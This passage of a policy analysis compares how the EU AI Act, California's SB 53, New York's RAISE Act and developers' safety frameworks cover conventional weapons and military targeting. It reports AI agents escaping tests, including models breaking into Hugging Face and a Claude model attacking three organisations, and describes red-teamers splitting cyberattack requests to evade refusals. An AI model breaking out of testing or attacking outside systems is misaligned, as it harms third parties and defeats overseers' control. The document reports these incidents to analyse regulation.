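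Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act. Recital 97 partly supports this warning. It says the model duties do not apply to models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to draft staff memos could rely on this exemption. Relying on it would be harder if the company ran the model on its own computers and sold the resulting target lists to a ministry, because the model would then be essential to a service. The company would presumably reply that the service was exclusively military, which leads back to the unsettled argument about systems and models.

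The Act exempts testing before release, so it does not regulate a provider's laboratory study of a model's military abilities. But by the time the provider places a model with systemic risk on the market, it must have carried out the assessment that Article 55 requires. The Code goes further and calls for signatories to assess risk throughout development.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it can now demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

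The amendments of July 2026, known as the digital omnibus, left the model duties in place. Apart from the delay for high-risk systems, the main changes the Future of Life Institute lists are new bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, and simpler paperwork for smaller companies. The omnibus also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Better enforcement could make providers take the Code's open-ended search for risks more seriously, but it does not add conventional weapons to the specified risks.

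The first inquiries concern AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that escaped from tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said such requests concern security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

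By 6 December 2026 the Commission had taken no action beyond these requests, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, since both happened during testing.

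OpenAI's case is especially hard for the Commission. According to the company's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The exemption for testing before release seems to fit such a model well. The Commission might answer that a test that breaks into another company's computers is no longer only a test, or that a provider with other models on the market must also manage risks from its research. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident but may not require reports of future ones.

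The inquiries show that the research exemption does not stop the Commission from asking questions, but not yet that the Commission can punish anyone for what happens in a test. They also reveal little about how it would treat conventional weapons, because hacking falls under cyber offence, which signatories must always assess. In a case about military capabilities, the Commission would first have to establish that the provider should have identified the risk.

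### The example model under Article 55

Suppose that training the example model took more than 10²⁵ operations and that its developer has signed the Code.

**Form (a), the public service,** is on the EU market, so the developer must assess all four specified risks and look for others. It must also consider published cases of people using similar models to develop weapons. If the developer decides in good faith that conventional attacks are not a systemic risk, it can release the model without finding out whether the model can locate the vehicles, plan the strike or coordinate the drones. The AI Office could dispute that decision, and would have a stronger case over drone attacks inside the EU than over a distant war.

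**Form (b), the version made for a defence ministry,** can be hard to separate from the public service because the Code counts versions fine-tuned for different purposes as versions of the same model. When signatories assess a model's risks, they must include its most advanced versions and counterparts of these with few or no safeguards. A military version that no longer refuses requests about targets could meet that description, so the developer might have to include it when assessing the model family, even though the ministry's system is exempt. The developer would still have to test only for the specified risks and any others it had identified. The Code is mainly concerned with malicious users, not with a ministry that uses the model as intended to get better at planning strikes. The national security argument would be strongest if the company had trained form (b) separately and sold it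 to nobody else, and the ministry would then probably be the only body able to insist on a test.

**Form (c), the downloadable weights,** is on the EU market if the developer makes them available there, and releasing them for free does not remove the systemic-risk duties. The developer must finish a full risk assessment before publication. Its safeguards must suit how it plans to distribute the model, and the Code's examples include withholding the weights at first. A foreign army or armed group that only runs the weights has no testing duty under Article 55. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* discusses the possibility that a contractor that modifies the weights for a ministry may itself become a provider. The contractor would then have the same arguments for staying outside the Act as the supplier of form (b).

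## What do California and New York count as catastrophic risk?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so states have written their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The California and New York laws both cover "frontier models", the general-purpose models that took the most computing power to train, and most of the duties they impose depend on the term "catastrophic risk". Each law defines that term by a closed list and gives developers no duty to assess risks outside it. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, names four risks and directs providers to look for others.

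### California's definition as a test

The definition takes up one long sentence in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A catastrophic risk exists only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm.
3. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the cost of damaged and lost property exceeds $1 billion.
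4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, a frontier model does at least one of the following:
   - provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
   - acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
   - evades the control of its developer or user.

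Many conventional attacks would meet the first four conditions, so the fifth is the main one that excludes them. Under the fifth, a model's help with a CBRN weapon counts even if a person directs every step, but a cyberattack or a killing counts only if nobody is meaningfully supervising the model.

The act doesn't define several important words, including "foreseeable", "expert-level" and "meaningful". Other words are broader than they look. Because the act covers "storage", a developer can contribute to a catastrophe by guarding its model weights badly. "Property" includes intangible property, though a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as a loss.

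### The exclusions

SB 53 excludes three sources of risk from the definition. One is information a model gives out that is also publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the act's term for a general-purpose model). A developer can therefore cite a chemistry textbook as the other source, but not a rival's chatbot. Another is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little to the second condition.

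The remaining exclusion is for "lawful activity of the federal government". It depends on who is acting and whether the act is legal, whereas the EU's military exclusion depends on the purpose. It applies to the FBI as well as the Air Force, but not to the British army or an arms company acting on its own behalf. The model itself remains subject to the law, so a developer that sells to the Pentagon must still assess the catastrophic risks that its other users could create.

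Under a clause at the end of California's act, the act also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer could presumably withhold certain test results if a Pentagon contract forbade publishing them. New York's law has the same three exclusions but no such clause. In both states, developers may redact published documents to protect US national security, as long as they keep the full version for five years.

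### Who has to comply, and what the definition triggers

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. The small vision models that steer drones are far below the compute threshold.

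The definition of catastrophic risk determines most of what developers must write down and report:

- A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses models against them, reduces the risks and uses outside evaluators.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, stating its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.
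- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
- A large developer must send the same office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models that it uses internally, normally every three months.

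The act does not require any specific test of a model. The developer chooses the thresholds and methods in its own framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including one that breaks its framework. But the act defines a framework as a set of protocols for *catastrophic* risks, so the attorney general probably could not enforce a chapter on conventional weapons that a company added voluntarily.

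The same limit affects other parts of SB 53. The ban on misleading statements about risk covers only catastrophic risk. Safety staff who report a serious danger to the public get special protection only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. An employee who thought a model gave too much help to people building rockets would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, or show that the company had broken SB 53 in some other way.

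The incident-reporting rules are slightly wider. Most of them depend on a catastrophic risk, but theft of a frontier model's weights is also a critical safety incident if it results in death or any bodily injury, by whatever means. If an armed group stole a model and used it to build a rocket that wounded one person, the developer would have to report the theft. The developer would have nothing to report if the group had built the rocket with a public chatbot or with weights the developer had published.

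### How the list became shorter

California's earlier attempt, SB 1047, used the term "critical harm". It covered mass casualties from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and acts by an unsupervised model that would be crimes if a human committed them. According to Inside Global Tech's summary, it also covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity, so a bombing that killed hundreds of people could plausibly have qualified. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

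Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 followed in 2025 without SB 1047's catch-all or its ban on risky releases, and legislators weakened it further before it passed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and made assessments of internal models confidential.

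New York began with a different definition. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), also used the term "critical harm" and set the minimum at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it. In March 2026 she approved the replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which copies California's definition and exclusions almost word for word.

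| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | SB 53, and RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, including attacks for which the model gives instructions | Only as crimes without meaningful human intervention | Only without meaningful human oversight |
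| Other crimes by a model | Any crime, if unsupervised | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or helping with one | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Catch-all for similar harms | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on risky releases | Yes | Yes | No |

The amendment widened New York's law by roughly halving the number of casualties required and adding models that evade control. But it also shortened the list of crimes, and its removal of "aiding and abetting" matters for conventional weapons. The December version counted a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would amount to aiding and abetting a crime if a human did it. One could argue that this covered a chatbot that explains bomb-making to a stranger with nobody at the company watching. A developer would have replied that the user's requests were human intervention, and that a chatbot cannot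 form the intent that the crime requires. The amendment also added an exclusion for lawful federal activity.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares procedures in the two states' laws, and New York's remain stricter on some points. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. A new office in New York's financial regulator will supervise developers and can consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps use that power to ask developers what they know about conventional weapons, though it cannot change the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

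### Five attacks

Suppose that an attack kills 60 people at once, that the developer could have foreseen the danger, and that the model contributed materially. The first four conditions are then met, and whether the risk counts as catastrophic depends on what the model did and who was using it.

**Help with a conventional bomb.** A man with no training uses a chatbot to design a large bomb, then builds it and sets it off. This is not a catastrophic risk under either law, because the model did nothing on the list. The bomb is not a CBRN weapon, since chemical weapons, as the term is normally used, harm people through toxicity, not blast. The killing is murder, but the man committed it, and the model only advised him. If he tricked the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, a prosecutor might argue that it had evaded its developer's control, but that reading is strained, since the user got round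 the safeguards. The result changes if he asks for help adding radioactive material to the bomb, because it is then a radiological weapon.

**Drone targeting under human direction.** An armed group's analyst has a model search drone footage for people and vehicles, then approves the strike it recommends. This doesn't meet the condition that there be no meaningful human oversight, because the analyst approves the strike. That is less certain if the analyst approves every suggestion after a two-second glance, which a court might not consider meaningful oversight. Many real campaigns would also not meet the single-incident condition. Twenty strikes that kill three people each cause 60 deaths, but probably not in one incident.

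**A model that kills without oversight.** The group instead lets the model choose its targets and attack them by itself. This counts even if nothing malfunctions, because more than 50 people died, nobody was supervising the model, and its conduct would be murder if a human had done it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act therefore cover some conventional violence, if the model itself carries it out.

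However, this case applies only if the frontier model itself is "doing" the killing. If it only wrote the software for a small model on board the drone, as Claude did for the drone team in Anthropic's account, the developer can say that the small model did the killing. The condition about crimes also limits what counts in war. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in a lawful attack does not normally commit murder, so a foreign army's autonomous strike on a barracks might not count, while a strike on a market probably would.

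If American forces use the model to make the same autonomous attack, the exclusion for lawful federal activity removes it from the definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion doesn't cover unlawful attacks, but neither law provides a way to decide whether a military operation was lawful, and a state's emergency services office or financial regulator seems unlikely to rule on that.

If a model broke into a hospital network and shut down equipment, killing 60 patients, the attack would meet every part of the definition if the model chose and carried it out unsupervised. If a hacker directed the model, the attack would not meet the oversight condition. SB 1047 would have been broader, because it covered a model that gave instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. A series of smaller thefts might total more than $1 billion and still not qualify, because the harm must come from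 a single incident.

The definition therefore treats the same number of deaths differently depending on the weapon and how much a human was involved. It excludes the kinds of attack that most resemble present-day warfare, in which people use a model to work faster or fill gaps in their skills, because a human is involved.

### What the example model's developer would owe

Suppose the developer of the example model is large and training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For **form (a)**, the public service, the developer must publish a framework and a transparency report. It would have to consider whether the model could carry out a fatal attack without a human in charge, and the model's ability to coordinate drones is relevant to that question. The laws would not prompt the developer to test whether the model can find vehicles in imagery or plan a strike for a human commander.

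**Form (b)**, the version made for a defence ministry, gets no automatic exemption. Supplying a model to any third party for use counts as deploying it, and if the fine-tuning modified the model substantially, the developer must publish a new transparency report. If the customer is the Pentagon, the federal exclusion, national-security redactions and, in California, the contract clause could leave little in that report. The federal exclusion does not apply to a foreign defence ministry, but the ministry's staff would normally direct the model, which is enough to keep most of the model's uses off the list.

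Publishing the weights, **form (c)**, is also deployment, so the developer has to assess catastrophic risk first. An army or armed group that only runs the weights is not a frontier developer. New York's law is clearer about foreign developers, because it covers any frontier model that is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 contains no territorial rule, and Cooley notes that California's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

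### Is a short list defensible?

The best argument for a closed list is that companies can tell what it covers. A developer that must report incidents within days and risks a fine for misleading statements needs to know what counts as catastrophic. One could object that nobody could tell what SB 1047's catch-all covered. In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, one reader warned that a court could easily stretch the phrase "other grave harms", while another was confident that judges would apply the law as written.

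The list also matched the evidence that legislators had. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a statement from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, reports that Newsom's experts had found growing evidence that models could help novices with CBRN weapons and that people could lose control of models. Anthropic's account of users developing rockets and attack drones appeared only in 2026. Legislators were aware that evidence can arrive too late. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted a warning that acting early might prove pointless, but waiting could leave society unprepared.

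Feasibility also matters. Wiener's office described SB 53 as putting into law commitments that the big developers had already made voluntarily, so those developers had staff and methods for at least some of the listed risks. For conventional weapons, companies and state agencies lack the expertise, a problem that also arises under the EU's Code. Defence is also mainly a federal responsibility.

Critics can answer that none of this justifies leaving out conventional weapons. The list could include one more item, such as expert-level help in building a guided missile or a large explosive device, and still be closed and clear. The existing casualty threshold and the exclusion for public information would keep trivial cases out. Supporters also can't easily say that the list is reserved for harms on the scale of a pandemic, because the threshold is just over 50 people. Timothy McVeigh's truck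 bomb, made largely of fertiliser and fuel, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. The federal government's responsibility for defence explains why a state would exempt the US military, but it doesn't explain leaving out bombings by private individuals.

The argument from evidence has weakened since 2025. It is also partly circular, because developers are required to publish assessments only for the listed risks, so evidence accumulates on those risks. Feasibility seems to me the more serious objection, but it supports phasing in a test or starting with a simple one.

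From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". From 2028, New York's new office must publish a yearly report, which can recommend changes to any part of the law. Adding conventional weapons to either state's definition would take new legislation, which Congress may prevent.

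### Illinois and the federal bills

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the law's main innovation as a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. An auditor checking compliance will therefore have no reason to ask about conventional weapons. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws, which all share this omission, as essentially a national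 framework.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the California and New York laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge it. The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a civil liberties group, argues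 that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

Congress can preempt state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have done so for three years. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group welcomed parts of the bill but still objected to preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

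The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' casualty threshold and the exclusion for lawful federal activity. It broadens the first item on the list to cover help with a "cyber weapon", and the help need not be "expert-level" as long as it is not publicly available. A model that guided a hacker could therefore count, which partly closes the gap in the cyberattack case. Conventional weapons remain off the list, and their omission would matter more than in the state laws because the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could not suspend a model merely because it was helping people build guided rockets.

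The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. A state that wanted to require tests for conventional weapons could argue that the ban does not apply because these weapons are not a "catastrophic risk" under the federal definition. A developer would answer that the testing requirement is in effect transparency regulation.

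The bill's prospects are uncertain. It went to committee in July, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors must reintroduce them. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones in force. Under that version, California or New York could still add conventional weapons to its list if whoever applied the test agreed that a longer list was more protective.

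## Which military capabilities do AI developers test in practice?

Developers can test more than the law requires. Anthropic's 2026 study of targeting and conventional weapons, which included the photograph test, assessed abilities that the California and New York definitions largely leave out. But Anthropic published it as separate research, and the tests that companies commit to running on new models mostly concern chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

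Developers make those commitments in safety frameworks, which SB 53 now requires large developers to publish. They report the results in system cards, which they publish alongside new models.

### What the safety frameworks cover

AI developers cover similar domains. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, described a consensus forming around CBRN and advanced cyber threats, among others. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three areas and mentions separate work on "other domains". Google DeepMind's framework has a longer list, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises. Anthropic has both a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to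 meet California's SB 53.

| Framework | Main risk domains | Conventional weapons, targeting or autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Weapons development is an example of automated research, but the evaluations cover only AI research |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | CBRN; cyber offence; sabotage and loss of control | Not a listed domain |
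| Google DeepMind, 2025 version, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Not a listed domain |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Not a listed domain |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Not a listed domain |
| Microsoft, February 2025 version | CBRN; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Not a listed domain |
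| xAI, August 2025 version | Malicious use, chiefly CBRN and cyber; loss of control | Extra safeguards for requests that risk large-scale violence or terrorism |

xAI's mention of large-scale violence is the broadest wording in the table, but it concerns which requests the company's Grok models should refuse. The benchmarks in the same framework tested knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking.

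Anthropic's policy is unusual in naming weapons development and explaining why the company does not test for it. One of its four thresholds concerns AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. The policy gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research under this threshold, because current models are probably strongest there and it is easier to assess than the other fields. The company adds that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

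That is a sensible way to choose which field to test first, but a model's skill at AI research is a poor guide to its skill at weapons work. Someone designing a rocket needs help with materials, propulsion and guidance, and a model might be good at those but mediocre at AI research. The threshold is also very high. The rocket cell in Yemen needed to replace a few software engineers, not a large team of leading scientists, so a model could provide all the help the cell wanted without coming near the threshold.

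The policy sets an equally high bar for what counts as a catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, to mean harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It declines to adopt any statutory definition and addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A bombing that killed 60 people would pass California's casualty threshold but would hardly count as catastrophic in Anthropic's sense. Anthropic leaves lesser dangers to its rules for users and its research on social effects.

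Anthropic has considered governments as dangerous users, though in connection with CBRN weapons. According to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), a March 2025 revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop such weapons. A similar threshold for missiles or drones would therefore fit the policy's existing structure.

Frameworks could also include an open-ended search for new dangers, as the EU's Code of Practice expects. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored most companies near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, because their frameworks focused on predefined categories and had no process for detecting others. The evaluation predates the Commission's enforcement powers, so companies may have improved since. Conventional weapons would be an easy test of a process for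 detecting new risks, because their danger is well known.

### What the system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The card's chapters cover biological and chemical risks, automated AI research, cyberattacks, harmful requests, misuse of agents, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), model welfare and general abilities. No heading in the table of contents is about conventional weapons, targeting or military planning.

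The card assesses automated research in "key domains", which it defines to include weapons development. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. All of this evidence is about AI research, so the finding is not direct evidence about weapons development.

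Even that evidence is disputed for the next model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision that the model was still below the threshold. He cited an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. His review follows the card's main chapters and lists no test of conventional weapons. He concentrates on what is new in each card, so he would probably have mentioned a first test of military planning.

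AI developers do measure some abilities with military uses, but as selling points. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the model scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, which came out about ten weeks earlier. The page also advertises the model's ability to design hardware components and coordinate more than a thousand AI agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

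None of this shows that Fable 5.2 could guide a drone, because moving a simulated robot arm is very different from flying an aircraft in bad weather, and coordinating software agents is different from flying a swarm. But a jump of that size in robotics is a good reason to run a military test, much as a jump in biology would prompt a closer look at biological weapons. The main safeguards that the product page describes are for cybersecurity and biology.

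OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks it, as an agent, to help plan a violent attack. This result covers how the model responds to the request and doesn't measure how good the plan would have been if the model had agreed.

### Why a refusal is not a capability result

Three kinds of evidence about weapons are easy to confuse:

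- A **usage policy** is a rule for customers. It tells them what the company forbids.
- A **refusal test** measures how often a model declines harmful requests, or answers them safely, in a particular set-up.
- A **capability assessment** measures what the model can do when it tries.

Changing a usage policy does not change what a model can do. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, while still forbidding customers to develop weapons with its services. This did not affect its models' ability to plan a military operation. A policy gives the company grounds to close an account, but someone has to notice the violation first.

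The results of refusal tests depend heavily on the set-up as well as on the model. For the 5.1 card, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the developer interface, without any standing instructions, 94.67% of the model's responses were harmless. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on its consumer website, the figure was 99.53%. The weights were identical, so the difference of almost five percentage points came entirely from the set-up.

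The model did somewhat worse than its predecessor on targeted violence, among other areas. In longer conversations without the website's instructions, it also did worse on tracking and surveillance and on violent extremism. These are probably the tests in the card most relevant to finding a target or planning an attack. They show that the model sometimes helps when it shouldn't, but they don't show whether the help would work.

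Refusal tests can also miss dangerous help that a user obtains in pieces. The outside team Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known cyberattacks and never got a complete attack from that model alone. But in four sessions, the testers split the job into requests that looked defensive or educational and used a less capable model to complete the attack. Anthropic's policy permitted most of those requests, and the company expects that weaker models could have done as well on their own. Military work would be at least as easy to divide, because many of its parts have civilian uses. A model could help with every part and still get a perfect refusal score.

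Testers assessing a model's capabilities try to keep refusals from affecting the result. Anthropic did much of its biological testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and scored that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist). Biologists gave it a median score of 2. Two chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. This disagreement suggests that such scores depend heavily on which expert is using the model.

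Anthropic also ran an exercise that did not require participants to design a weapon. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of generalists. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

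That design would transfer well to conventional weapons. For example, engineers with no air-defence experience could plan the protection of an airfield against drones, with and without the model, and experienced officers could grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. The exercise would measure some of the knowledge an attacker needs without anyone having to design or build a weapon. It would still be a proxy, since a good defensive planner is not necessarily a good attacker.

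Suppose the public service, form (a) of the example model, refuses every request to plan a strike. Its refusal score does not apply to form (b), which the developer has trained to help a defence ministry. Anyone who downloads form (c) can remove the refusals with further training. A capability assessment of the underlying model would be informative about all three forms, although the developer would need to repeat it for form (b) if military fine-tuning had added new skills.

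### What public evaluators look for

Governments have their own testers, who can draw on classified knowledge that companies lack. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The department gave CAISI its current name in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These priorities closely match the risks covered in the developers' frameworks.

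An earlier American list was wider. In November 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) with several other parts of government, including the Defense Department. Its domains included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". California and New York later settled on lists that leave out conventional warfare.

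The TRAINS announcement named the domain but did not describe any test, threshold or timetable. The taskforce's results could also be classified, in which case a developer might learn that its model was good at finding targets without the public finding out. TRAINS is therefore evidence that a government can define the domain and assemble suitable experts, but not that anyone has tested a particular model.

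When Britain's AI Security Institute took its current name in February 2025, the government said it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's examples did not include conventional weapons, though it said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which could supply military expertise. The institute helps test commercial models before release. Mowshowitz lists its work on Fable 5.2 among the alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves, not what it could contribute to a war.

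### Did the law or the practice come first?

The companies' lists were already narrow before the laws passed, so statutory definitions do not appear to be why companies ignored conventional weapons. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, about two years before SB 53 became law. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the October 2024 version required stronger safeguards for models that could help develop CBRN weapons or carry out research autonomously. The Frontier Model Forum described its industry consensus in June 2025, three months before California acted. Senator Wiener's office described SB 53 as putting existing voluntary commitments into law.

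Officials and developers seem to have arrived at the list together, before any of these statutes existed. In July 2023, several leading developers promised the White House they would test for biological, chemical and radiological risks and for cyber capabilities. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI described dangerous models as those that could help non-experts with CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. California's definition has much the same items. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then companies had established the categories in their policies.

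They were partly responding to the same worry, that AI could let a few people kill on a scale that only states could before. That worry explains why biological weapons came first. It explains less convincingly why conventional weapons are still missing, now that Anthropic has published its rocket and drone cases. Yet in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would make developers test for "a defined set of catastrophic risks", and the set did not include conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four categories as biological weapons, the large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research and development. If Congress adopted that proposal, a company's priorities would again become the legal minimum.

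The law does influence testing, most clearly in the domains it has added. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, but the company's compliance framework, written for California and the EU, covers cyberattacks. The 5.1 system card also refers to a "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold". That threshold most likely exists because the EU's Code makes manipulation a mandatory subject, although Anthropic was already testing whether its models would help with influence campaigns. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also introduced an exploratory threshold for manipulation. Drafts of the Code had been circulating since late 2024, so it is hard to tell whether Google DeepMind was following the EU or had reached the same view independently.

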